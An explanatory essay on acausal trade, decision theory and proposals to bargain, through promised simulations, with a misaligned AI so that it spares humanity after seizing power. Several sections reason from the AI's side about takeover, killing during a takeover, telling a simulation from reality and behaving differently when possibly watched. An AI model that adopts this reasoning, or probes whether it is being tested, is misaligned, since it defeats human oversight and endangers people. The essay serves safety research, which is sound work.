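# Acausal trade and bargaining with possible superintelligent simulators

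## How parties that cannot communicate could trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. For example, two civilisations might be so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. One wants the universe to have more music, the other wants it to have more forests, and both care about distant places as well as their own. If each could work out how the other reasons, each might set aside some land for what the other wants, expecting the other to do the same. Neither could ever check whether the other had done so, or retaliate if it had not.

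Acausal trade comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Rolf Nelson, David Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt have each argued that a misaligned artificial intelligence (one whose goals are not the ones its makers wanted) might spare humanity after seizing power, because someone beyond its reach would reward it for doing so. That someone could be a simulator, who runs a simulated world and can reward or stop the minds in it, or a civilisation that survived its own AI. Whether such an offer could change anyone's behaviour depends on the answers to a few puzzles about prediction.

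### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best known of them in 1969. A predictor sets out two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has put the million in only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has left by the time the agent chooses, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

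Say the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the agent chooses. A one-boxer finds the million with probability p and can expect p × $1,000,000. A two-boxer finds it only when the predictor has slipped, and can expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing brings more when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which rearranges to 2p > 1.001, or p > 0.5005. So the predictor need only be right more than 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin. At 99%, the accuracy that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assume, the one-boxer expects $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000.

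Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The choice can't affect whether the million is there, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so a CDT agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Leaving the $1,000 behind is strong evidence that the million is there, so an EDT agent takes only the other box.

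Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has a working model of the agent, so in effect the procedure runs twice, once in the predictor's head and once when the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two runs to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. It makes little sense to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. An FDT agent therefore takes one box, because it imagines the prediction changing with its choice, even though no signal travels into the past.

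All three agents maximise the expected value of an outcome V, but they make different suppositions when evaluating an act a. The EDT agent computes E(V | act = a). The CDT agent computes E(V | do(act = a)), where "do" means changing the act and its effects while holding everything else fixed. The FDT agent applies "do" to the output of its decision procedure rather than to the act.

### What any trade requires

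The break-even condition can also be written as (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, where 2p − 1 is how much more likely the agent is to get the million by one-boxing than by two-boxing. More generally, it makes sense for an agent to give something up when that difference in probability, multiplied by the value of what the other side would give, exceeds the value of what the agent gives up. If the difference is zero, the agent has no reason to give anything up, however generous the other side may be.

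Soares gives two examples in which the other party's action doesn't depend on the agent's decision. In the first, a being fills both boxes regardless of what the agent will do, and an FDT agent takes both. In the second, the agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The FDT agent defects, because it cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants, and the rock's "move" doesn't depend on anything.

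The best way for an agent to treat one party can depend on who else it expects to meet. Suppose a tenth of its opponents are rocks, and the rest are players who cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. The agent then does better by cooperating with rocks, because otherwise the other players would not cooperate with it.

In a trade, each party's action must depend on the other's. In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor has to predict, because the agent already knows the predictor's rule. Two strangers must each have grounds to think that the other's cooperation depends on their own. A party that cooperates on a hunch, and would have cooperated just as readily with a cheat, gives the other no reason to cooperate in return.

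### Paying after the coin has landed

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the opaque box holds. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a case in which the agent already knows the outcome. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The two will never meet again. Nesov adds that the coin also lands tails in nearly all the branches, or diverging histories, of a many-worlds universe, so almost no other version of the agent receives the prize either.

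Once the coin has been tossed, paying cannot help the agent. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both keep their money. But before the toss, a disposition to pay had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for a disposition to refuse.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that pays. The proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT), which says to follow the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. Dai's agent represents the ways the world might be as a list of programs, some of which run the agent's own code at certain points. When the agent receives an observation, it considers how all those programs would run if its code responded with each possible act, and picks the act with the best total result. It still counts the heads world after seeing that the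 coin landed tails. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a later, tidier version, in which the agent scores every complete mapping from observations to acts before observing anything, then uses the best one to look up what to do.

FDT and UDT are closely related, and the term "logical decision theory" covers both. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred formulation also ranks whole policies.

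### Three routes to a bargain

An agent might reach a bargain with a party it will never meet because it suspects it is in a simulation, because it follows the best overall policy, or because it takes its own choice as evidence about others. These reasons depend on different assumptions, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument gives a reason to suspect that we are simulated. A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate many minds like those of its ancestors. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must hold: almost no civilisation at humanity's level survives to gain that power, almost none that gains it runs many such simulations, or almost all minds with experiences like ours are simulated. If civilisations at our level produce an average of N simulated histories, each as populous as the original, simulated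 minds make up N/(N + 1) of the total, which is about 99.9% when N is 1,000. Someone who rejects the first two possibilities, and has no other evidence about which kind of mind they are, should conclude that they are probably not in base reality, the physical world that is not a simulation.

An AI could reason the same way, and a bargain would then require no unusual decision theory. If the AI is in a simulation, and the simulator rewards mercy, then mercy causes the reward. A CDT agent can multiply the chance that it is simulated by the size of the reward, and compare the result with what it would give up by showing mercy. Matolcsi's proposal relies on this calculation. The agent must want something the simulator can provide, and it must estimate the chance that it is simulated, which is difficult.

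The forum thread *Why is it a 50⁄50 chance?* contains an awkward variant of Nesov's puzzle. Omega asks for $101, would return only $100, and makes its prediction by running two simulations of the player. As a policy, paying loses 50 cents on average. But suppose Omega runs the simulations only when the $100 is at stake, and the player, on hearing the request, reasons that two of the three minds who might be hearing it are simulated. Paying now looks worth about $33 (two-thirds of $100, less a third of $101) to a player who cares what the real one ends up with. The number of simulations has changed the advice, even though the payoffs are the same. Soares would not frame the question that way. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, he holds that when an algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which one is really you.

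An agent on the policy route can be certain that it is in base reality and still pay, because it considers whether a policy of paying earns enough in the worlds where somebody else holds the resources and responds to that policy. But somebody else might respond the opposite way. One commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If q is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so refusing is the better policy once q passes about 33%. Others in the thread replied that Omega has, by hypothesis, already turned up. An agent that updates on what it sees can readily give that reply. For an updateless agent, it depends on how far back the reasoning should start, which is disputed.

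The evidential route needs neither a simulator nor a predictor. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, which asks them to choose C or D. Choosing C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, while choosing D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $5 if all choose D and $38 if all choose C, but a player always earns more by choosing D, whatever the others do. However, the players also learn from the letter that they were picked because they think alike, so choosing C is evidence that others are choosing it too. C has the higher expected payoff if choosing it raises the expected number of other players who choose C by more than 2.5 out of 19, so the evidence doesn't have to be overwhelming.

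Oesterheld extends this to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. His example is someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can gain one more unit of value by her own standards, or create 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy societies. Choosing the 100 is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere, whose worlds have plenty of art but much suffering, will reduce that suffering at little loss to their own goals. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her, and she should even help those who never could, since her choice may be correlated with that of a third party who can. Human choices may not provide evidence of this kind.

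EDT agents can also be exploited. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a homeowner who has heard that termites may have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

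### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he thinks the theory is both wrong and badly presented. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they make a one-time payment of $1. An FDT agent refuses because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane because the blackmail has already happened, so the agent can no longer avoid it.

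Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do best. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the letters they never receive. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he doesn't accept this as a test of rational choice. He also argues that a CDT agent with a vengeful streak would deter blackmailers just as well.

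In his stranger case, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents don't procreate, he probably wouldn't exist, so if he follows FDT, he procreates and is miserable. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that the comparison is unfair, since the CDT agent can take his own existence for granted while the FDT agent has to secure his. That explains why the FDT agent does worse, but it hardly makes FDT's advice more attractive to a man who plainly exists.

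In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz adds Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, and those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated such cases, and they claim that their decision theory is superior only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem. The Revenge demon instead rewards behaviour in a different problem. The distinction is real, but they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely, and Schwarz sees no reason to call his demon less fair than Nozick's predictor. For a would-be trader, whether a demon counts as fair matters less than how many demons reward one-boxers and how many reward two-boxers, which is the No-mega problem again.

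Schwarz's technical objection, which has no good answer so far, is that an FDT agent must suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of which consequences to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The answer is obvious enough for an exact copy, but for an alien mind that reasons somewhat as one does, FDT provides no method for working out how much its behaviour would change along with one's own. CDT also has problems. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) proves that no theory in a broad class, which includes the standard versions of CDT, can recommend both betting on a deterministic physics that the agent believes in and two-boxing in every Newcomb-like case.

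The best reply to the blackmail objection concedes part of it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT as a theory of what an agent should have bound itself to do, and leaves open whether doing it is rational when the time comes. Schwarz himself accepts that an agent who learns of Newcomb's problem before the prediction, and can bind itself to one-box, should do so. He would deny only that the agent is still making a decision when it later takes the one box.

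That may be all the agreement one needs to predict what a powerful AI will do, because software that can rewrite itself can make binding commitments. But a CDT agent has reason to commit only when the commitment can still cause a benefit. It would commit to one-boxing before a predictor examines it, but not afterwards. So a CDT agent that rewrites itself might honour bargains with those who model it after the rewrite and ignore anyone who had already finished predicting it. This limit doesn't apply to the simulation route, because the agent's actions can still influence a simulator who is watching.

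## The offer to an AI that may be simulated, and its price

In 2007, Rolf Nelson posted to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, a plan for using such a simulator against a rogue AI. He imagined two versions of the year 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to compute a quantity C to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

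Nelson planned to make a loud public promise in 2007. If the friendly AI came first, then around 2050 he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have been, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and run it until it had to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy chose to do so, Nelson would shut it down before it could compute C. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly and found a harmless way to compute C, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise, and could not be sure that it wasn't the copy. In case this promise was badly designed, Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one.

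In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson listed ways an AI might turn out to be deterrence-proof. He thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying given the stakes. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the general idea "anthropic capture": an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

Nelson's example is convenient because computing C is a finite task and the answer is just as good if a simulated machine finds it. The simulator can therefore grant or withhold what the AI wants. But a paperclip maximiser, the standard toy case of a misaligned AI, may have no interest in simulated paperclips. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes a similar objection from Donald Hobson. An AI that cares only about the real world knows that nothing it does in a simulation matters, so it will act as if it is real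 even if it suspects otherwise. To influence such an AI, a simulator has to reward it outside the simulation.

### Matolcsi's terms

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes doing this. The simulators are the descendants of a civilisation that solved alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended) and went on to control much of the reachable universe. They spend a small part of their resources simulating many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over its world and hasn't yet built smarter successors. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the simulators can use real planets, surround them with fake stars, and wait for life there to evolve and build AI.

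When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. It must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming the humans. Then it must rewrite its code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It has to do this before it becomes much smarter or better informed, because after that it might be able to tell whether it is in a simulation. Trying to find out first counts as a refusal. After the rewrite, the AI may conquer the rest of the universe. If it is in base reality, it will gradually become confident of that, but it will already be committed to protecting the humans.

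An AI that does all this gets 10 planets in the simulators' own universe, with some constraints against torturing sentient beings. Matolcsi would give fewer planets in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover, but would still give 2 to an AI that permanently left some humans alive and free. He would add another 10 for improvements to Earth that he approves of and its inhabitants don't really object to. If the AI refuses, the simulators stop it and, at best, give it a server to run on.

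Matolcsi would ask for much more from an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, since such an AI has little use for a whole universe. It would have to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power, and in return the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only spared the humans, the simulators would give it a 50% chance of survival. If it harmed the humans unnecessarily, that chance would be at most 25%. Greenblatt objected that other simulators would also make demands of such an AI, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan was likely to fail.

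### Why the offer must not be a threat

Turchin proposes that a friendly AI simulate billions of rogue AIs and switch off or severely punish any that do not become benevolent. This is a threat, meaning a commitment to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying out the harm leaves the threatener worse off.

Soares argued in 2022 that a capable AI would ignore such threats because yielding invites more of them, which is also why an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer. People who threaten the AI because it might work have no reason to carry out the threat once they see that it doesn't. To change the AI's behaviour, they would have to be willing to spend resources on punishing copies of it while knowing that this achieved nothing. Soares was less sure how the AI would respond to someone that stubborn, but he suspected that it would still refuse, because otherwise other agents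 would rewrite their own minds to become just as stubborn, hide the evidence, and take whatever they could get.

In 2010, a commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection to Nelson's plan. The rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world, so anyone who simulated it would find that the change had already been made. One reply was that this helps only if the simulator gives up on AIs that have modified themselves this way. Suppose the simulator switches them off instead. Let g be the AI's chance of computing C if it leaves the Earth alone, b its chance if it converts the Earth, and r the probability that it is real. A modified AI converts the Earth and succeeds with probability b × r, while an AI that heeds the threat leaves the Earth alone and succeeds with probability g. If b is 99% and g is 90%, modifying itself improves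 the AI's chances only if it is more than about 91% sure that it is real.

Matolcsi avoids the problem by leaving an AI that refuses no worse off than if nobody had made the offer. A paperclip maximiser that refuses everywhere still gets the whole universe wherever it is real, and a server wherever it is simulated. It would gain nothing by making itself ignore offers, and it would miss out on the planets. An AI could still ignore offers for another reason, such as one on Nelson's list whose goals forbid it to let anyone manipulate it through punishments or rewards.

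Whether an offer is a threat can also depend on what the AI values. Soares pointed out that an AI might care about the average experience of all its copies. Suppose the real AI gets a reward of 1, and the simulators create a thousand copies that refuse the offer and get 0.1 each on the simulators' servers. The average drops to about 0.10, so this AI would rather not have been simulated, and Soares expects it to treat the offer as a threat and ignore it. Greenblatt agreed that simulating such an AI could be a threat, and Matolcsi replied that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximisers. Matolcsi's terms for an AI that only wants to survive have a similar weakness. Simulated copies may be glad to have existed, but an AI that doesn't know whether it is a copy sees a risk of being switched off that it would not otherwise face.

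### What the simulators must pay

Suppose that civilisations like ours solve alignment with weight q and fail with weight 1 − q, where weight is how much a world counts when the AI adds up outcomes across all of them. Sparing humans costs the AI C in the worlds where humans failed. In the worlds where they succeeded, simulators pay a total of T. If the AI values every extra planet equally and expects the simulators to keep their word, it gains from a policy of sparing humans when qT > (1 − q)C, or

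T > C(1 − q)/q

Soares gave much the same condition in the comments under Matolcsi's post. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth taking when 1/(X × Y) of a universe is more than the AI would use to preserve the humans.

At q = 0.1, the simulators must offer more than nine planets for the AI to gain by sparing one. Matolcsi's offer of 10 is just enough, leaving the AI with an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 planets. He says that 10 is a made-up number, and that the simulators should give more if success turns out to have been less likely. If q is one in a billion, they would have to offer about a billion planets, still a small share of the resources of a civilisation this size. Soares estimates that a star system holds roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, so even a billion star systems would be only 10⁻¹⁵ of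 the total.

But the AI may lose more than a planet. The quickest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable, so sparing humans could delay the AI. Distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay costs about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. Expanding aliens could also claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have got here already, and he concludes that a year's delay costs at most one hundred-millionth of reachable resources. The formula then gives these minimum payments:

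| Cost to the AI of sparing humans | Price at q = 0.1 | Price at q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 9 planets | About 1 billion planets |
| One year's delay, Ord's estimate | One part in 560 million of the universe | One-fifth of the universe |
| One year's delay, Matolcsi's upper bound | One part in 11 million of the universe | 10 universes |

If a year's delay would lose the AI as much as Matolcsi's upper bound, the simulators could not compensate it once q falls below about one in 100 million, even if they spent everything they have. He accepts that odds of one in a billion would make this a difficult trade. He thinks it would be quite easy to persuade people to give up a fraction of one ten-millionth of their resources. At q = 0.1, a full ten-millionth would compensate the AI for losing up to 1.1 hundred-millionths of its resources, barely more than the upper bound for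 a year's delay.

The delay could be shorter than a year. An AI might want to spend a long time thinking before it launched probes it could lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars. Another commenter expected an AI that spared humans to lose a non-trivial fraction of the future, partly because a slower start gives someone else time to build a rival AI. Greenblatt estimated that simulators would have to offer between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources to prevent killing, but much more if they also want to change how the AI takes over. They would have to offer still more if AIs were competing with each other or if the AI preferred to have things sooner.

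An AI would give up far less by sparing the Earth's sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky considers an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. The AI would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault won't hand over the money just because he can afford to, and humans can't expect to earn the sunlight by working for the AI, which could probably make better use of it itself.

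Yudkowsky is arguing against people who think AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. His argument doesn't rule out Matolcsi's proposal, in which somebody compensates the AI for the sunlight. At q = 0.1, a simulator would have to offer Arnault about $695 for his $77, because he would have only a one-in-ten chance of collecting it. If a star system is 10⁻²⁴ of the universe, the AI could lose more than 10²⁵ times as much from a year's delay as from giving up the Earth's sunlight. The delay would also come at the start, whereas the AI wouldn't lose the sunlight until it had built the collectors.

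Another worry is that there are too many kinds of AI to reward. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe what a misaligned AI wants. That allows about 10³⁰ kinds, and giving each 10 planets would take more planets than the reachable universe contains. Matolcsi replied that no single civilisation has to reward them all. Each can pick an AI at random, and different branches of a quantum multiverse will pick different ones. If a fraction f of misaligned AIs want paperclips, and simulators pick paperclip maximisers equally often, then what is given up and the expected reward are both multiplied by f, so f cancels out. This requires simulators to pick each kind of AI about as often as it really arises.

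### Why not ask for half the universe?

Soares considers a version of the plan in which humans ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use that half to run copies of the AI and reward those that cooperate. Suppose the reward is 1% of the universe. An AI that cooperates keeps half and gets 1% back, for a total of 51%, while an AI that takes everything has 100%. The humans are offering the AI resources that it could have kept. Even if they returned their entire half, the AI would only break even.

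Matolcsi agrees that this fails. In his proposal, the resources come from worlds where humans solved alignment without the AI's help. Even so, half a universe is too much to ask for. With C = ½, the simulators would have to give up (1 − q)/2q universes, which is more than they own unless q is at least one-third. At q = ½, they would give up half a universe to get half a universe. Asking for a single planet is a better trade because many people care far more about saving the Earth than about having ten more planets in a universe they already control, and the AI has no such attachment to the Earth.

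### Does the number of simulations matter?

Matolcsi first based the proposal on the claim that if simulated AIs outnumber real ones, an AI should conclude that it is probably simulated. Soares replied with an example in which humanity survives in only a billionth of branches but simulates the AI a trillion times in each. The odds that the AI is simulated are then about 1,000 to 1. Soares said that it should take the universe anyway, because everything the survivors own amounts to only a billionth as much. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for a planet, not the universe, and Soares withdrew that part of his argument. He still maintained that the number of simulations makes no difference, which is true for an AI that counts total resources.

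To see why, suppose that the simulators run N simulations and give the AI R in each, so that T = N × R. The AI's chance of being simulated is qN/(qN + 1 − q), and its chance of being real is (1 − q)/(qN + 1 − q). It should spare the humans if the first chance times R exceeds the second times C. The denominators cancel, leaving qNR > (1 − q)C, which is the same condition as before. Running more simulations on a fixed budget makes the AI more likely to be simulated, but reduces what it receives in each simulation. In Soares's example, a budget of 10 million planets is worth a hundredth of a planet to the AI, whether the simulators give it all to one copy or divide it among a trillion. If they instead give each of the trillion copies 10 planets, the deal becomes attractive, but only because the total budget rises to 10 trillion planets.

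An AI that asks only how likely it is to be simulated would respond differently. If it wants to survive and doesn't care about planets, odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is simulated could be decisive, and the simulators could achieve those odds with very small rewards. Turchin reasons similarly, giving the AI a 50% chance of being simulated, a 10% chance that the simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is about its treatment of its creators. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of being switched off for harming humans. Since sparing them would take less than a millionth of its resources, he concludes that the AI gains at least 5,000 times what it gives up. This assumes that a simulated AI has as much to lose as a real one. A simulated paperclip maximiser would lose only what the simulators were going to give it, perhaps a few planets.

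Matolcsi accepts that, for an AI that maximises expected resources, a million simulations offering 10 planets each are no better than one offering 10 million planets. He would still run the million, because the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently and he expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the planets.

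## Whether the AI would accept

### Could it tell that it is real?

An AI that knows it is in base reality can expect nothing from a simulator who is watching it. Soares thinks the AI would know. In 2022 he considered a plan to train a young paperclip maximiser in increasingly complex games, so that it would never be sure whether it had reached the real world. He replied that the real world contains far more computing power than any game its makers could build. It is also the first world that convincingly explains how the AI came to exist, and the first where the computers running the AI are part of the world around them. Some things are also hard to fake. If the AI makes superintelligent trades on a stock market, a simulator may need actual human brains to work out how the other traders would react. If the AI can factor certain enormous numbers, it must have access to a great deal of computing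 power.

Matolcsi accepts this as an argument against simulations by present-day humans, but not against simulations by a civilisation that controls many galaxies. Soares's tests can only show that any simulator must have vast resources. Such a civilisation could run the traders' brains and supply the computing power, and it could interfere with the AI's senses or even its reasoning. A young AI also doesn't know what kinds of computer are possible outside a simulation, where the physics might be different. It would become confident that it was real only as it spread through space and the simulators had to fake more and more, but Matolcsi's terms require it to commit itself before then.

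But the early deadline may also be hard to meet, because the AI has to solve something like the alignment problem to bind itself and all its successors. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs, and he points out that it should solve the problem anyway before building anything smarter. An AI only just capable of taking over the world might still be unable to solve it without first becoming much smarter, which his terms forbid.

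*Alignment by default*, a 2024 LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, proposes that the AI should never lower its estimate of the chance that it is simulated, whatever it finds. If an AI spares humans only until it sees evidence that it is real, nobody can trust it in the real world, where it will find that evidence. A simulator would therefore want to test for this. The simulator could also inspect the AI's computations, so it would be risky for the AI even to work out whether it is simulated. This is a good reason not to look for evidence, but the argument is weaker for an AI that has already come across conclusive evidence, unless the AI is updateless.

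The simulators' ethics could also help an AI work out whether it is in one of their simulations. Matolcsi wants every being in the simulations to end up glad that it exists. A permanently miserable AI might therefore conclude that no such simulator had made it and that it could safely kill everyone. An AI might also create a miserable being to see whether anyone intervened, which Matolcsi would count as a forbidden test. He would keep the ethical rule anyway, because he considers it more important than dealing with this case, which he thinks is unlikely.

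### Why would a simulator reward mercy?

Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. They might instead reward it for achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. A commenter under *Alignment by default* made the same objection. The simulators might be testing the AI's willingness to kill its creators, its design for a sphere of solar collectors, or any number of other things that would lead to human deaths. Human survival is a very specific outcome, and the simulators who reward mercy have to outweigh all the others combined.

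The post's author replied that hardly anyone would run a simulation to reward killing, and that in most other cases the deaths would be a by-product the AI could avoid while giving up almost nothing. A simple example supports this reply. Some simulators reward an AI in proportion to the sunlight it collects, while others offer the same maximum reward only if it spares humans. If the AI leaves a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it loses 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reward for sunlight and earns the whole reward for sparing humans. It should leave the gap unless the simulators who want sunlight outweigh those who want mercy by more than about 2 billion to one.

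The reply is weaker if the simulator is running a contest. The commenter imagined developers testing many AIs for a video game and releasing whichever performs best. An AI that sacrificed even a tiny part of its performance might then lose everything to one that didn't. They also imagined a powerful AI using simulations to find the best way of getting rid of humanity, in which case sparing humans would defeat the simulation's purpose.

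Matolcsi expects the AI to ask who would want to simulate Earth just as humans were building powerful AI. The most obvious candidates are those who went on to control the universe from Earth, either humanity's descendants or a misaligned AI. Matolcsi thinks the descendants would have at least as much reason to run such simulations as a misaligned AI would. If so, the chance that a given simulator is friendly is at least as high as humanity's chance of success, say 10%.

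The other 90% need not cancel this out, because simulators who don't care how the AI treats humans don't affect its choice, however many there are. A misaligned AI might simulate its own origins to learn what kinds of AI arise elsewhere, but that would give it no reason to reward the simulated AIs for killing anyone. One commenter expected a good share, perhaps most, of the detailed simulations that humans make to be for entertainment, and their makers might not reward anything either.

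The AI would also have some direct evidence, since Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and learn that some humans really intended to keep their side of the deal. Probably few people would publish the opposite promise. Still, he concedes that the AI might think of so many reasons for simulating Earth that it gives up trying to please anyone, or that it might try to please unfriendly simulators.

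Even friendly simulators might have nothing acceptable to offer. Matolcsi finds it quite plausible that an AI trained on human data would have strong preferences about what happens to humans. If it wanted to control the people in its own world, planets elsewhere would be no substitute. If it wanted to commit atrocities, the simulators couldn't in good conscience give it planets for that purpose. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute that both sides could accept, but an AI that expected the negotiations to fail would have no reason to hold back.

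### Would the AI reason this way?

An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that such an AI wouldn't be capable of the complicated plotting needed to take over. He is not sure, though, because some people are shrewd at politics and deception but would never take an argument about simulations seriously. *Alignment by default* says that something like a language model probably would follow the argument, and that developers have some control over this through their choice of technology and training.

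If the AI takes seriously a 4.5 in 10 billion chance that it is being tested, it should take equally seriously the chance that surviving humans will defeat it or build a rival. Those dangers shrink as the AI gains control, so the argument for mercy is strongest when nobody can resist the AI.

For the same reason, an AI that accepts the offer might still kill a great many people during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct planets for the deaths, but a real AI is competing for the whole universe. If about 10²⁴ star systems are within reach, raising its chance of winning by one in 10²⁰ is worth 10,000 star systems. Matolcsi expects the AI would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to winning, though it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason.

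Even a CDT agent can accept the offer while it thinks it may be simulated, so the AI's decision theory matters mainly once it is sure that it is real. A CDT agent would then stop bargaining, but a UDT agent might still accept. The real AI is in something like a prisoner's dilemma with its simulated copy. Both reason in the same way, but if they accept, the real AI gives up a planet and the copy gets the reward.

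Soares writes as though a superintelligence would follow some form of logical decision theory. But the first AI capable of taking over might not follow one yet, and its training might have pushed it towards CDT.

### What language models do

Some evidence comes from a set of questions that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and another 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. Oesterheld's team found that models that reason better about decision theory also tend to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause, but one suspicion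 is that the models are trained on text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. EDT usually gives the same answers to these questions as FDT and UDT, so the trend is mainly a move away from CDT.

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinions by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and telling each model how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, treating its opponent as a separate player it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

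The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest rather than concern for the other player. But some were easy to influence. Three cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. A superintelligence deciding whether to give up a planet would presumably check whether the other party's behaviour depended on its own.

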